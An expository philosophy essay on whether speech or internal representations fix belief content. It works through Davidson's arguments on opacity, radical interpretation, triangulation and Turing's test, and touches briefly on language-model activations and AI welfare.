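# Can words alone fix what a mind believes, and what do internal representations add?

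## What does it mean to fix the content of a mental state?

A belief is about something, and a desire is for something. Philosophers call this the content of the state, and English usually expresses it with a "that" clause, as in "she believes *that it is raining*." Beliefs, desires and other states directed at something that can be true or false are called propositional attitudes. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, argued that only a speaker's sentences could reveal the fine distinctions between one belief and another. Researchers in artificial intelligence now look for belief-like states inside neural networks by measuring and altering the networks' internal activity, without asking them anything. Both lines of work raise the question of what fixes a state's content, and how precisely.

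A woman walks into a dark room and flips a switch. She wants the light on, and she believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Davidson called such a pair a primary reason, and the entry *Donald Davidson* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he held the pair both makes sense of the action and causes it. Neither state alone would lead her to act. If she believed that the switch ran the waste disposal, the same desire for light would not lead her to flip it.

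In Davidson's own version of the case, a prowler is outside, and she also alerts him by flipping the switch. The same event can be described as flipping the switch, turning on the light, or alerting the prowler. She turned on the light intentionally, but she did not intentionally alert the prowler, because she had no idea he was there. Whether she acted intentionally therefore depends on how the event is described.

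### Opacity and grain

Belief reports have the same sensitivity. Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman stories, believes that Superman is a hero but does not believe that her mild colleague Clark Kent is one, even though Clark Kent is Superman. Classical logic allows one name for a thing to replace another, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out that this rule seems to produce bad inferences about mental states. From "Superman is Clark Kent" and "Lois believes that Superman is a hero", the rule lets us infer "Lois believes that Clark Kent is a hero", which looks false. Swapping two names for one thing can turn a true belief report into a false one, a feature called opacity.

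The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out two principles, both going back to Saul Kripke, that make the odd conclusion hard to accept. If a competent speaker sincerely and reflectively accepts a sentence, she believes what it expresses. If she denies the sentence or withholds acceptance, she does not believe what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is a hero" and denies "Clark Kent is a hero". If the two names can be swapped, she both believes and fails to believe the same thing. She would also hold a belief together with its negation, and she could not find the mistake however carefully she thought. That seems unfair to Lois, who is ignorant rather than irrational. Under both principles, we infer what she believes from how she responds to sentences, so the standard case for opacity already relies on speech.

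Some philosophers, known as "naive Russellians", still accept the conclusion. They hold that Lois does believe Clark Kent to be a hero, and that the report is true but misleading, just as "John is sober today" is true but misleading about a man who never drinks. They defend this with John Perry's distinction between *what* someone believes and *how* she believes it. Lois believes one thing about one man in one way and its negation in another, and she would be irrational only if she believed both in the same way. The claim about misleading reports is the weak point, because it requires ordinary speakers to realise, at some level, that they mean more than they literally say when they report Lois's beliefs, and there is little sign that they do.

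The dispute is about whether content can differ between two descriptions of the same fact. Content is fine-grained if it can and coarse-grained if it cannot. Superman is Clark Kent, so "Superman is a hero" and "Clark Kent is a hero" describe the same fact, but Lois accepts only the first sentence. If content is fine-grained, the sentences give her two things to believe, and she believes one of them. If content is coarse-grained, there is only one thing for her to believe, and her confusion must come from something in her mind other than the content of her belief.

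### What propositions are

How finely we must distinguish contents depends on what beliefs are relations to. They are usually taken to be relations to propositions. A German speaker and an English speaker who both believe that the earth is round would express this in different sentences, but they believe the same proposition. Propositions are also what is true or false in the first instance. Philosophers agree far more about these roles than about what sort of thing fills them, and Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, asks whether any single notion is suited to them all.

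One proposal treats belief as a relation to sentences instead of propositions. Because "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are different words, it easily distinguishes believing that Superman is strong from believing that Clark Kent is strong. But Alonzo Church objected that Lois might speak only German and still believe that Superman is strong, without being related to any English sentence. Rudolf Carnap replied that she need only accept *some* suitably related sentence, but he then had to explain "suitably related" without bringing back shared propositions. Animals are also a problem for this proposal, since they don't speak a language. W. V. O. Quine was willing to treat a mouse's fear of a cat as its "fearing true" an English sentence, but few have found this convincing.

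Words can also be too coarse to distinguish mental states. In another of Kripke's cases, Peter knows of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, but doesn't realize they are the same man. He may believe of the pianist that he has musical talent and of the politician that he has none. The name is the same both times, and the "that" clause alone does not separate the two states.

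A different tradition identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. Learning something then means ruling out some of the worlds compatible with what one believes. Speaks (2023), in *Propositions as sets of possible worlds*, lists some attractions of this view. It explains how Bertrand Russell could believe that Big Ben is bigger than Gottlob Frege's earlobe without ever having considered the matter, since Big Ben is bigger in every world compatible with his beliefs. It may also suit the belief of a dog who saw his master bury a bone and starts to dig. The dog could not tell a real bone from a good fake, so a sentence-like proposition about bones seems too exact to be what he believes.

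The trouble is that any two propositions true in the same worlds become one proposition. Write |S| for the set of worlds in which S is true, and W for the set of all worlds. If N is a necessary truth, such as that there are infinitely many primes, then |N| = W, and so

|S and N| = |S| ∩ W = |S|.

Speaks illustrates the consequence with an example. Suppose Jeff believes that USC, an American football team, was overrated. By the equation, he also believes the conjunction that USC was overrated and there are infinitely many primes. Someone who believes a conjunction believes each part of it, so Jeff believes that there are infinitely many primes and, by the same reasoning, every other theorem of mathematics. Robert Stalnaker, a leading defender of the view, answers that people in such cases learn a contingent fact about what a sentence expresses. Speaks worries that this reply turns all ignorance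 of mathematics into ignorance about words.

*Hyperintensionality* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between contents that are true in all the same worlds. Belief seems to be such a concept, and this is a large part of the appeal of structured propositions, whose parts are arranged much like the words in a sentence. *Structured Propositions* (1997), from the same encyclopedia, writes the proposition that Jason loves Patty as [j[L[p]]], a structure made up of Jason, the loving relation and Patty. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every world, but they express different structures because only the first has the property of being a bachelor among its parts.

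Whether structure helps with the Lois case depends on what a name contributes to it. If a name contributes only the man himself, as neo-Russellians hold, Lois's two sentences express the same structure. Frege held that a name inside a belief report stands for its sense, a way of presenting the man, so on his account the structures differ.

| What contents are | Does "Superman is a hero" differ in content from "Clark Kent is a hero"? | Does "Bachelors are unmarried" differ in content from "Brothers are male siblings"? |
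|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes |
| Sets of possible worlds | No | No |
| Structures of objects and properties | No | Yes |
| Structures of senses | Yes | Yes |

How much a method for finding out beliefs must reveal depends on which account of content we choose. If contents are sets of worlds, an observer who has discovered which man Lois takes to be a hero has identified the content of her belief, but if they are structures of senses, the observer must also discover how she is thinking of him.

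### Three senses of "fix"

The claim that words, or brain states, fix the content of a belief may be about evidence. When Lois tells a friend that Superman is a hero, the friend learns what she believes. Her remark fixes the content for the friend by revealing it, as a thermometer shows a nurse a patient's temperature without causing it.

The claim may instead be about what makes the content what it is. In his dissertation, *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) reports a common thought that our having beliefs and desires cannot be a basic fact about us, and that we must have them in virtue of other facts. Philosophers disagree about which facts these are. On the picture Speaks describes as widely accepted, to have a belief is to be in a physical state, probably a brain state, with certain further properties, and public words get their meanings from the mental states of the people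 who use them. He defends something close to the reverse, that the meanings of sentences in a shared language help make many beliefs the beliefs they are. If he is right, Lois's words can help determine what she believes as well as provide evidence of it.

It may also turn out that nothing makes the content fully definite. Stalnaker once proposed that having certain beliefs and desires just is being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. On this account, the woman at the switch could want light and believe that the switch brings it, or want to signal to a neighbour and believe that the switch does that. More of her behaviour would exclude some pairs, but a strange enough desire can always be combined with a strange enough belief to yield the same movements. Speaks calls the result "wild indeterminacy" and notes that defenders add further constraints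 to limit it. Indeterminacy can also be much milder. In *Frege's Puzzle and In-Between Cases of Believing* (2011), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in the debate about Lois, that a report of her belief must be determinately true or false once the context is clear.

These claims are easy to confuse, and interpretationists such as Davidson combine them deliberately. They hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for belief. On this view, if two interpretations fit all the evidence an interpreter could have, there is no hidden fact about which is right. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states will conclude instead that the interpreter should examine the speaker's inner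 states.

### Vehicles and activations

Looking inside a mind means looking for vehicles, the physical states that carry contents, such as patterns of firing in a brain. A vehicle has properties that its content lacks. For example, the sentence "snow is white" may be in black ink, but its meaning is not black. Representationalists about belief hold that to believe something is to have a vehicle with that content and the right causal powers. Perry's distinction between what Lois believes and how she believes it can be understood as one between content and vehicle. A philosopher who wants coarse-grained content can explain her confusion by her vehicles, because she has two for one man and has never connected them.

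In a language model, the obvious candidates for vehicles are activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer for each piece of input. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it. From the final layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program selects one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the token after that. Researchers can measure all the numbers computed along the way, and they train small classifiers, called probes, to read properties off them. A successful reading would still leave open what makes an activation about snow, or about Superman.

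### Why it matters for moral status

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and one common ground for that status is that things can go well or badly for it. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. Hedonists say that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes. Objective list theorists point to goods such as knowledge and achievement. Desire satisfactionists say that a life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. If they are right, whether anyone can benefit or harm an AI system depends on whether it has desires and what it desires.

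In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue from this and other theories of wellbeing that some existing systems plausibly have wellbeing. Their main example is the language agent, a program that wraps a language model in a larger structure with files for observations, goals and plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a group of these agents and ran them in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went around town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like, and it used their answers in its plans.

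Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this agent against the leading theories of desire. It is disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about, which satisfies theories like Stalnaker's. An interpreter would struggle to make sense of its many conversations without attributing this goal to it. It also contains sentences that express the goal and help cause its behaviour, which is roughly what representationalists require. So the agent has desires, which can be satisfied or frustrated, and on the desire theory it can therefore fare well or badly. They think the argument, though inconclusive, is strong enough to give the conclusion significant probability and to justify extreme caution. They are much less sure about a bare language model, whose desires may not be stable enough for it to count as an agent.

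Veit disputes this inference in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replying that their arguments do not show that AI agents could have welfare without consciousness. Other critics start from the desire theory itself. Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Turning on each radio does not seem to make his life better, so many desire theorists count only "genuine" desires. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that if genuine desires must be connected with experience, non-conscious systems may have no welfare even though they have desires of some other kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a desire could instead count as genuine if it comes from reasoning towards the agent's basic goals and not from an abnormal process such as addiction.

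They also pass quickly over content in their representationalist step. A line in a file about a Valentine's Day party has the same English meaning whoever reads it, but it doesn't follow that the agent wants what the line means. The agent may want the party, or its desire, if it has one, may be to produce text that fits its description, whether or not the party happens. Much of its behaviour in Smallville would be the same either way. But if the party were cancelled, then on the desire theory an agent that wanted the party would lose something, while an agent that wanted only to produce fitting text would lose nothing as long as the text continued.

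## Why did Davidson think fine belief content shows only in speech?

Davidson's difficulty about a dog is much like the one about the agent in Smallville. The example comes from Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who thought that dogs have beliefs. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so he rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching would say that he thinks the cat went up that oak tree, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

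In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson grants that the onlookers have some evidence for their explanation of the dog's behavior. They take him to want the cat, to run where he does because of a belief about where it went, and to bark from frustration. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time? His running, pawing and barking fit every answer equally well, and Davidson found it hard even to make sense of the questions.

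Davidson had already made the point in *Thought and Talk* (1975). We say that a dog knows his master is home. But if the master, Mr Smith, is also the president of the bank, we have no idea how to decide whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. We constantly draw such distinctions with people. Someone can intend to bite the apple in her hand without intending to bite the only apple with a worm in it, even if they are the same apple. It is also hard to see what a dog could do to show that he had a conditional thought, or a general thought rather than a long list of particular ones.

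### The argument in steps

The argument is spread over the two essays, and it can be put like this:

1. Belief reports are opaque, as the reports about Lois and Superman are.
2. Anyone who says that the dog believes the cat went up that oak, and who means "believes" as we mean it of people, must therefore allow that this differs from believing that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.
3. What the dog does without words fits both reports.
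4. A belief has its content only as part of a network of beliefs. To choose between the reports, an observer would have to know many of the dog's other beliefs, and his behaviour leaves those open too.
5. Speech can separate the reports. A speaker can accept one sentence and reject another about the same tree, and she can go on to accept or reject the further sentences that belong with each.
6. So unless a creature does things that we can interpret as speech, the evidence does not justify the fine distinctions we draw when we report beliefs.

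The third step seems only partly open to experiment. Davidson considers a man who is offered an apple and a pear and takes the apple. He may prefer apples, or he may prefer the one on his left, the red one, the one he saw first or the one he thinks costs more. An experimenter can swap the fruit around and see whether he still takes the apple. Davidson accepted that repeated trials make some readings more plausible than others, but he thought the experimenter would still have to find out when the man counts two options as the same. Trials can separate only the features that an experimenter can vary independently, and some descriptions apply to exactly the same things. Philosophers usually suppose, for example, that every creature with a heart also has a kidney. A scientist might still want to discover a creature with a heart without wanting to discover one with a kidney, and her choices among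 animals would not show which she wanted.

Someone who thinks the dog has beliefs may try to avoid the second step by claiming less about what he believes. She says, of that oak tree, that the dog thinks the cat went up it. She identifies the tree in her own words and makes no claim about how the dog thinks of it. Davidson replied that she no longer has to find the dog's own description of the tree, but the dog must still pick it out somehow, and she must give some account of how he does.

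Perhaps the dog thinks of the tree as a tree. Holism, the view that each belief depends on many others, makes this harder to establish. Davidson argued that to think of something as a tree, one needs many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, that they need soil and water, that they have leaves or needles, and that they burn. The same goes for thinking of something as a cat, and for hoping or fearing that the cat went up the tree. Each further belief raises the same problem as the first, so it doesn't help narrow the first one down, and we soon reach beliefs of which Davidson says "we have no idea at all how to tell whether a dog has them".

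Davidson said there is no fixed list of these beliefs that a thinker must have. That seems right, since a small child who has never heard that trees need soil can still think about a tree. But it makes the fourth step hard to test. No particular gap in the dog's knowledge would show that he cannot think about trees, and Davidson gave no measure of how many gaps are too many.

Davidson held that a creature can have thoughts only if it can express many thoughts and interpret what others say. This is narrower than the slogan "no thought without words", because he did not hold that each thought needs a sentence to express it, and he allowed that speakers have thoughts they cannot find words for.

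### Radical interpretation

The fifth step needs its own support, because a sentence is evidence of a belief only to someone who knows what it means. If we could learn what a speaker's words meant only by first finding out her beliefs, speech would reveal fine belief content no better than the dog's behavior did. Davidson answered with a thought experiment called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter works out what a speaker means and believes without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of the speaker's mind.

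As Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter begins with the speaker's utterances and the circumstances in which he makes them. Davidson also assumes that she can tell when the speaker holds a sentence true, which she can often do without understanding it. But whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what he takes it to mean and what he believes. In an example of Quine's, a speaker holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit runs past. The word probably has to do with rabbits if he believes that a rabbit is running past, but it may mean something else if he takes the animals for the spirits of his ancestors. The interpreter knows neither what he means nor what he believes, and she needs each to find the other.

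The interpreter starts by holding belief fixed, assuming that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and that his beliefs are mostly consistent. This is the principle of charity. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, note that Davidson later divided it into correspondence, the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are largely true by the interpreter's standards, and coherence, the assumption that he is largely rational. The interpreter can then match sentences to circumstances. One piece of evidence might be that Smith held "It is raining" true at eight o'clock on 26 August, and that it was raining near Smith at the time. After enough cases like this, she proposes that "It is raining" is true for a speaker at a time if and only if it is raining near the speaker then.

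Because a speaker can produce endlessly many sentences, the interpreter needs a theory that lets her work out when each one is true from its words and how they are put together. Davidson took the form of this theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages in this way.

The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right, but eventually he will say or do something that makes no sense on that assumption. She then decides that he has made a mistake and adjusts her account of his beliefs, his meanings or both until everything fits together. "Error is what gives belief its point," Davidson wrote in *Thought and Talk*. As long as the two agree about everything, she can treat his sentences as reports of how things are and doesn't need to mention his beliefs.

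Davidson thought that an interpreter has to be charitable, even to people who seem foolish. He asked whether some of the ancients believed that the earth was flat. We identify the earth partly by its place among the large, cool, solid bodies that circle a very large, hot star. If the ancients believed none of this, he wondered whether their belief was about this earth at all. When a person is wrong about too many things, it is no longer clear that they are wrong about any particular thing. The interpreter therefore looks for the best overall agreement, and she accepts mistakes about theory more readily than mistakes about what is in plain view.

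A theory that only predicts which sentences are true will not by itself produce fine distinctions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. But because snow is white and grass is green, it is equally true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Both statements match a true sentence with a true condition, but the second is useless as a guide to German. Davidson replied that the same words turn up in other sentences. An interpreter who took "Schnee" to mean grass would go wrong when a German pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee". She also wants her statements to hold as laws, and the one about grass does not. If snow were some other colour, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were green.

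The holism that counted against the dog therefore helps the interpreter of speech, because each new sentence limits how she can interpret the others. Suppose she arrives in Metropolis knowing no English, but she knows that the reporter in glasses and the man in the cape are one person. Lois holds "Superman is a hero" true and "Clark Kent is a hero" false. If the interpreter considered only who prompts each name, she would have to attribute contradictory beliefs about him to Lois. But Lois also holds "Superman is Clark Kent" false. No one of these sentences would be enough, but together they let the interpreter attribute a single mistake to Lois, the belief that there are two men, which makes everything else she says about them reasonable.

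### The unified theory

An interpreter can learn only so much from knowing which sentences a speaker holds true, because holding true is a yes-or-no matter. The meaning of a less observational word depends partly on what the speaker counts as evidence for applying it, and evidence comes in degrees. So the interpreter also needs to know how much the speaker's confidence in one sentence rises when she becomes more confident of another. Holding a sentence true also has no direct connection with action. Davidson took up both problems in his 1980 essay *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

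Davidson took as his model the theory of choice that Frank Ramsey developed in the 1920s. Ramsey also faced two unknowns, because a person's choice depends on how much she values the possible outcomes and how likely she thinks they are, and an observer sees only the choice. He solved this by first looking for an event that she thinks exactly as likely as not. Suppose that she would rather win a horse than a cow, but doesn't care whether she gets the horse on heads and the cow on tails or the other way round. If she doesn't care how the coin lands for its own sake, she must think heads and tails equally likely. With one probability known, an observer can use further bets to measure her values, and then use her values to find the rest of her probabilities.

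The bet is a problem for Davidson because the observer must know that the agent understands the offer as one in which heads brings a horse, which requires him to have already interpreted much of her language. Psychologists who test the theory usually describe the options in words and assume that the subject understands them as intended. Davidson therefore turned to Richard Jeffrey's version, which does without bets and attaches both probabilities and values to propositions. Because propositions are already meanings, Davidson replaced them with uninterpreted sentences. The interpreter starts from one kind of fact, namely which of two sentences the agent would prefer to be true.

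Write prob(S) for how likely the agent thinks it is that S is true, and des(S) for how desirable she finds its being true. A sentence can be true in more than one way, and its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by their probabilities. So if S and T cannot both be true, and at least one of them has some chance of being true,

[prob(S) + prob(T)] × des(S or T) = prob(S) × des(S) + prob(T) × des(T).

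Now let T be the negation of S. One of the two must be true, so their probabilities add up to 1, and the bracket on the left drops out:

des(S or not-S) = prob(S) × des(S) + prob(not-S) × des(not-S).

"S or not-S" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Nobody has any reason to welcome or regret it, so Jeffrey gives it the value 0. Putting 1 − prob(S) for prob(not-S), we get

0 = prob(S) × des(S) + [1 − prob(S)] × des(not-S),

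and solving for prob(S) gives

prob(S) = des(not-S) / [des(not-S) − des(S)].

If S has a desirability of 3 and not-S a desirability of −1, then prob(S) = −1 / (−1 − 3) = 1/4. As a check, a quarter of 3 and three quarters of −1 add up to 0. S is three times as far above zero as not-S is below it, so S must be a third as likely as not-S. The formula also implies that a sentence and its negation cannot both be better than a tautology, or both worse. For example, if S had a desirability of 3 and not-S a desirability of 1, the probability of S would be −1/2, which is impossible.

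Davidson used the rule just stated to explain how the interpreter can recognise a negation or a tautology before she understands the language. Suppose the speaker has an expression, written "|", that joins two sentences into a longer one whose truth depends only on theirs. The interpreter guesses that it means "not both", which would make S|S the negation of S and let her construct tautologies with "|". She then checks whether the speaker's preferences follow the rule for every sentence. Davidson argued that if they do, and the speaker is not indifferent between all sentences of the form S|S, then "|" can only mean "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and", "or" and "if" from this single connective, so the interpreter can identify those as well.

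Davidson points out that in Jeffrey's theory the same preferences fit more than one assignment of probabilities and desirabilities, so the numbers in the example are not the only ones possible. We can replace each sentence's desirability d by d / (1 + d/5) and its probability p by p × (1 + d/5). As long as every original desirability was above −5, this preserves the order of preference and still satisfies the averaging rule. But S now has a desirability of 1.875 instead of 3, not-S has −1.25 instead of −1, and the probability of S has risen from 1/4 to 2/5. Davidson was not troubled by this. He compared it with an interpreter's freedom to change the meanings she gives a speaker's words if she makes up for it in the beliefs she attributes to him.

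An interpreter who knows all the numbers has still not interpreted a complete sentence. She may know that the speaker gives S a probability of 1/4 and would be pleased if it were true, without knowing whether S is about a playing card or a visit from an uncle. She next looks for the patterns that reveal words such as "all", "some" and "is the same as". Then she watches what in the speaker's surroundings changes his probabilities. If he becomes confident of "The coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready, and loses confidence when it is not, she can guess when the sentence is true. For words further from observation, she looks at how his confidence in some sentences depends on his confidence in others.

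The numbers attach to sentences, so two sentences about one man can have different numbers. Suppose a bookmaker sells Lois one ticket marked "pays if Superman comes in first" and another marked "pays if Clark Kent comes in first". Both pay in the same circumstances, but she may offer six dollars for the first and one dollar for the second. If she instead had two unmarked levers, each wired to pay out when this man comes in first, she would have to learn by trial what they do, and she would learn that they always pay together. Her bets would no longer show the difference between her beliefs, although the beliefs would not have changed.

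The bookmaker could restore the difference without words by putting a photograph of a man in a cape on one lever and a man in glasses on the other. So wordless bets can sometimes show how someone thinks of a thing. But Lois's bets would show only that she treats two appearances differently. She might be betting on Superman, on whoever is wearing a cape, or on the man she saw fly last week, and an observer would need many more pictures to tell which. Some of her beliefs, such as that nobody in the office can fly, have no obvious picture. Sentences separate these possibilities easily because a speaker can build a new one for each distinction.

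Davidson called the unified theory a conceptual exercise, intended to show that an interpreter could in principle work out what a speaker believes, desires and means together, without assuming any of the three. He did not offer it as an account of how anyone learns a language. The theory requires a speaker whose preferences among sentences are very orderly. If the speaker would welcome both S and not-S, the calculation fails, and the interpreter must decide that he is confused or that she has misread "not".

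### From evidence to belief itself

The argument so far is about evidence. Davidson wanted to establish the stronger claim that a creature without speech has no beliefs at all. He said that his points about opacity and holism do not prove this. In *Rational Animals* he wrote that they suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language", and in *Thought and Talk* he denied that they amounted to an argument.

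The example of the dog shows why more is needed. He may have one of the two beliefs, though the onlookers can't discover which. He may have a coarser belief that doesn't distinguish between that oak and the oldest tree in sight. Or he may have no belief about the matter. The evidence from the window would be the same in each case.

Davidson dismissed the coarse-grained belief because he doubted that we are attributing propositional attitudes at all if we use "believe" while giving up opacity. But this will not persuade anyone who thinks that contents are sets of possible worlds, or a naive Russellian who accepts that Lois believes Clark Kent to be a hero. They already deny that changing the description must change what someone believes. For them, the dog's failure to distinguish two descriptions of the oak is no sign that he lacks a belief about it.

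Davidson also argued that attributing a belief or desire can be useful even when the attribution is false. People explain and predict what dogs do by giving them beliefs and desires, and there is no practical alternative. Davidson agreed that this can justify the habit, but he compared it with the case of someone who watches a heat-seeking missile and can explain its path only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified but is still wrong, because it was the missile's designers who had that desire. Davidson admitted that dogs are much more like us than missiles are, and that we often have no better explanation of what dogs do. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the attributions we make to dogs are false.

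Ellis identifies the premise we need to get from the evidence to the belief. He calls it (N): for any being that thinks, some possible interpreter could work out its beliefs if she had access to all its potential behaviour. Davidson clearly accepted this. (N) lets us conclude that whatever must be true of a mind for someone to interpret it must be true of every mind. Without it, we could draw that conclusion only about the minds that someone could interpret. Ellis compares this to chairs. A comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it does not follow that feeling good to sit in is part of being a chair.

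To show how little radical interpretation establishes by itself, Ellis imagines someone who thinks beliefs are objects gliding across an inner stage. Ellis thinks this picture is confused, but its defender could accept everything Davidson says about the interpreter's method. On this view, the interpreter must assume agreement and solve for meaning because she cannot see the stage, and when she succeeds, she has found out what was on it all along.

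Some philosophers reject (N). Colin McGinn says there could be a subject who refuses to let his experience shape his beliefs, even though nobody could interpret him. John Searle holds that conscious mental states could exist with all their essential properties without producing any behaviour. Ellis does not claim to refute (N), but he objects that Davidson relies on it without adequate support, because the support Davidson offers already assumes interpretability.

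Even with (N), the case against the dog is incomplete. The premise concerns all the dog's potential behaviour, everything he would do in any circumstances, which is far more than one chase or any set of trials we could run. To conclude that he lacks the belief about the oak, Davidson would have to show that nothing the dog could ever do would favour it over the belief about the oldest tree. He shows only that we have no idea how to tell. The stronger claim is plausible for a thought with several layers of "everyone" and "someone" in it, because it is hard to imagine any wordless behaviour that would count in its favour, but it is much less plausible for a thought about one tree.

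Davidson rejected a quicker argument that belief requires language, based on his own analysis of belief sentences. On that analysis, someone who says "Jones believes that snow is white" says that Jones believes something, and then produces a sentence, "snow is white", to indicate what. The argument adds that this sentence imitates something Jones would say if he were being honest, so only someone who can talk could have a belief. Davidson replied that this addition would be a proposal, which nobody has to accept. We do use our own sentence to describe Jones's state of mind, but the analysis doesn't rule out that a creature with no language could be in the same state.

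So he looked for another argument. He held that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which he thought it could get only through speech. The evidential argument concerns what an observer can learn from behaviour. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept all six steps and still hope to find the dog's belief by examining the dog's brain, though Davidson found it implausible that laws connect particular thoughts with particular neurological states.

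## Are words alone enough?

Davidson thought that the fine details of a belief show only in speech, but that speech alone is not enough to reveal them. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he argued that someone who sees only a machine's typed answers cannot tell what the machine means, or whether it means anything.

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. An interrogator types questions at two terminals, one connected to a woman and the other to a computer. The woman tries to help him work out which is which, while the computer runs a program designed to deceive him. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in five minutes. Davidson dropped the contest because a machine could win it by trickery, and because a machine might think even if it were easy to distinguish from a person. In his version, the interrogator questions a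 single object and decides whether it is thinking.

Suppose the object types good English, and its answers fit the questions and each other. Davidson accepted that this could not be an accident and that someone's thought must be responsible, but the thought may be the programmer's. She knows what "dog" means but may have given the machine only rules about which words go together. The machine would then have the syntax of English (the rules for combining its words) but no semantics (the connections between words and things). The interrogator can't tell this machine from one that means what it types, because he can't see what in the world causes its answers.

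Davidson wanted the interrogator in Turing's test to see more of how the machine deals with the world, not to look inside it. He complained that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". The interrogator needs to watch the object deal with things they can both see, and find out whether it produces "That's a dog" when a dog comes in. Its body therefore matters, because the object has to respond to many of the things the interrogator notices. Davidson didn't think the material mattered, and wrote that if the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers.

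Davidson thought present behavior was still not enough to fix what a word means. An engineer could give a computer sensors and a program that produces "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. If the computer has never encountered a dog, he held, it can't mean dog by "dog", and there is no reason to think it means anything. He compared it with a person who learned the word from "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but are a different kind of creature. Her word applies to cogs, so she is mistaken when she calls a dog a "dog", although she uses the word just as we do.

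In another essay from 1990, Davidson imagined lightning striking a rotten log and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. The copy would seem to recognise his friends and answer questions in what sounded like English. He believed the copy would have no thoughts, because it had no history of dealing with the things its words seemed to be about. But he saw no reason why an artefact with a suitable body and history could not think.

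### Triangulation

Watching a creature respond doesn't by itself show what it is responding to. Suppose it makes the same sound whenever a cow walks past. The cow causes the sound, but so do the light travelling from the cow, the pattern on the creature's retinas, and whatever brought the cow into existence. Davidson's solution was to add a second creature. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) explains how this is supposed to work. A child and an adult both respond to the cow, and each notices the other's response. If we trace the causes of the two responses backwards, they meet at the cow. This rules out the retinal patterns, because each person has their own. Davidson called this triangulation and held that a creature's thoughts about the world have definite objects only if it has communicated in this way.

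Ludwig objects that the child's and the adult's responses to the cow have too many causes in common. When two people watching the television news exclaim at the same moment, the screen, the signal, the studio and the reported event are all causes of both exclamations. Adding the second viewer rules out the first viewer's retinas as a shared cause, but not the screen or anything earlier in the causal chain. Similarly, whatever caused the cow is a cause of both the child's response and the adult's.

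It is also unclear which causes count as alike. We naturally class cows together, but a peculiar class of cows and several other things might fit the same responses. Davidson acknowledged that we choose the classes that come naturally to us. Ludwig replies that this brings in a fact about our own psychology and assumes that the other creature finds the same things alike. That assumption is safe for other people, but less safe for an animal that tracks magnetic fields or a machine that learned its classes from data.

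This defeats the claim that outward causes alone settle content. But a second observer does exclude some candidates, and an interpreter who has good reason to think the other creature classifies things as she does can exclude many more. Turing's interrogator can't exclude any this way, because he sees nothing beyond the terminal.

Davidson also used triangulation as an analogy for how a creature gets the concept of belief. If he were bolted to the earth, he wrote, he could not work out how far away many objects were, because he would have only one line of sight. He thought that a creature similarly needs someone else's point of view, available through language, before it can have the idea that it may be wrong. Ludwig answers that one person can have two points of view at different times. Suppose a woman sees a man on a hillside, walks closer, and finds a small withered tree. She now has a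 use for the idea that she was wrong, without having spoken to anyone.

### Does a machine need these connections to think?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that Turing was wrong but argues that Davidson gives no reason to think so. He imagines Robo-John, who behaves exactly like a man named John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. Robo-John has never had any connection with Plato, so he can't mean Plato by "Plato". Kuczynski grants this but says it deprives Robo-John only of certain concepts. A brain in a vat can't think about Socrates either, yet it can dream and do mathematics. It can also know what a leg is, because what makes something a leg is what it does for an animal. If it has no connection with Toonces the cat or Fido the dog, it can't think that Toonces is chasing Fido, but it can still think that something with pointy ears is chasing something with floppy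 ears.

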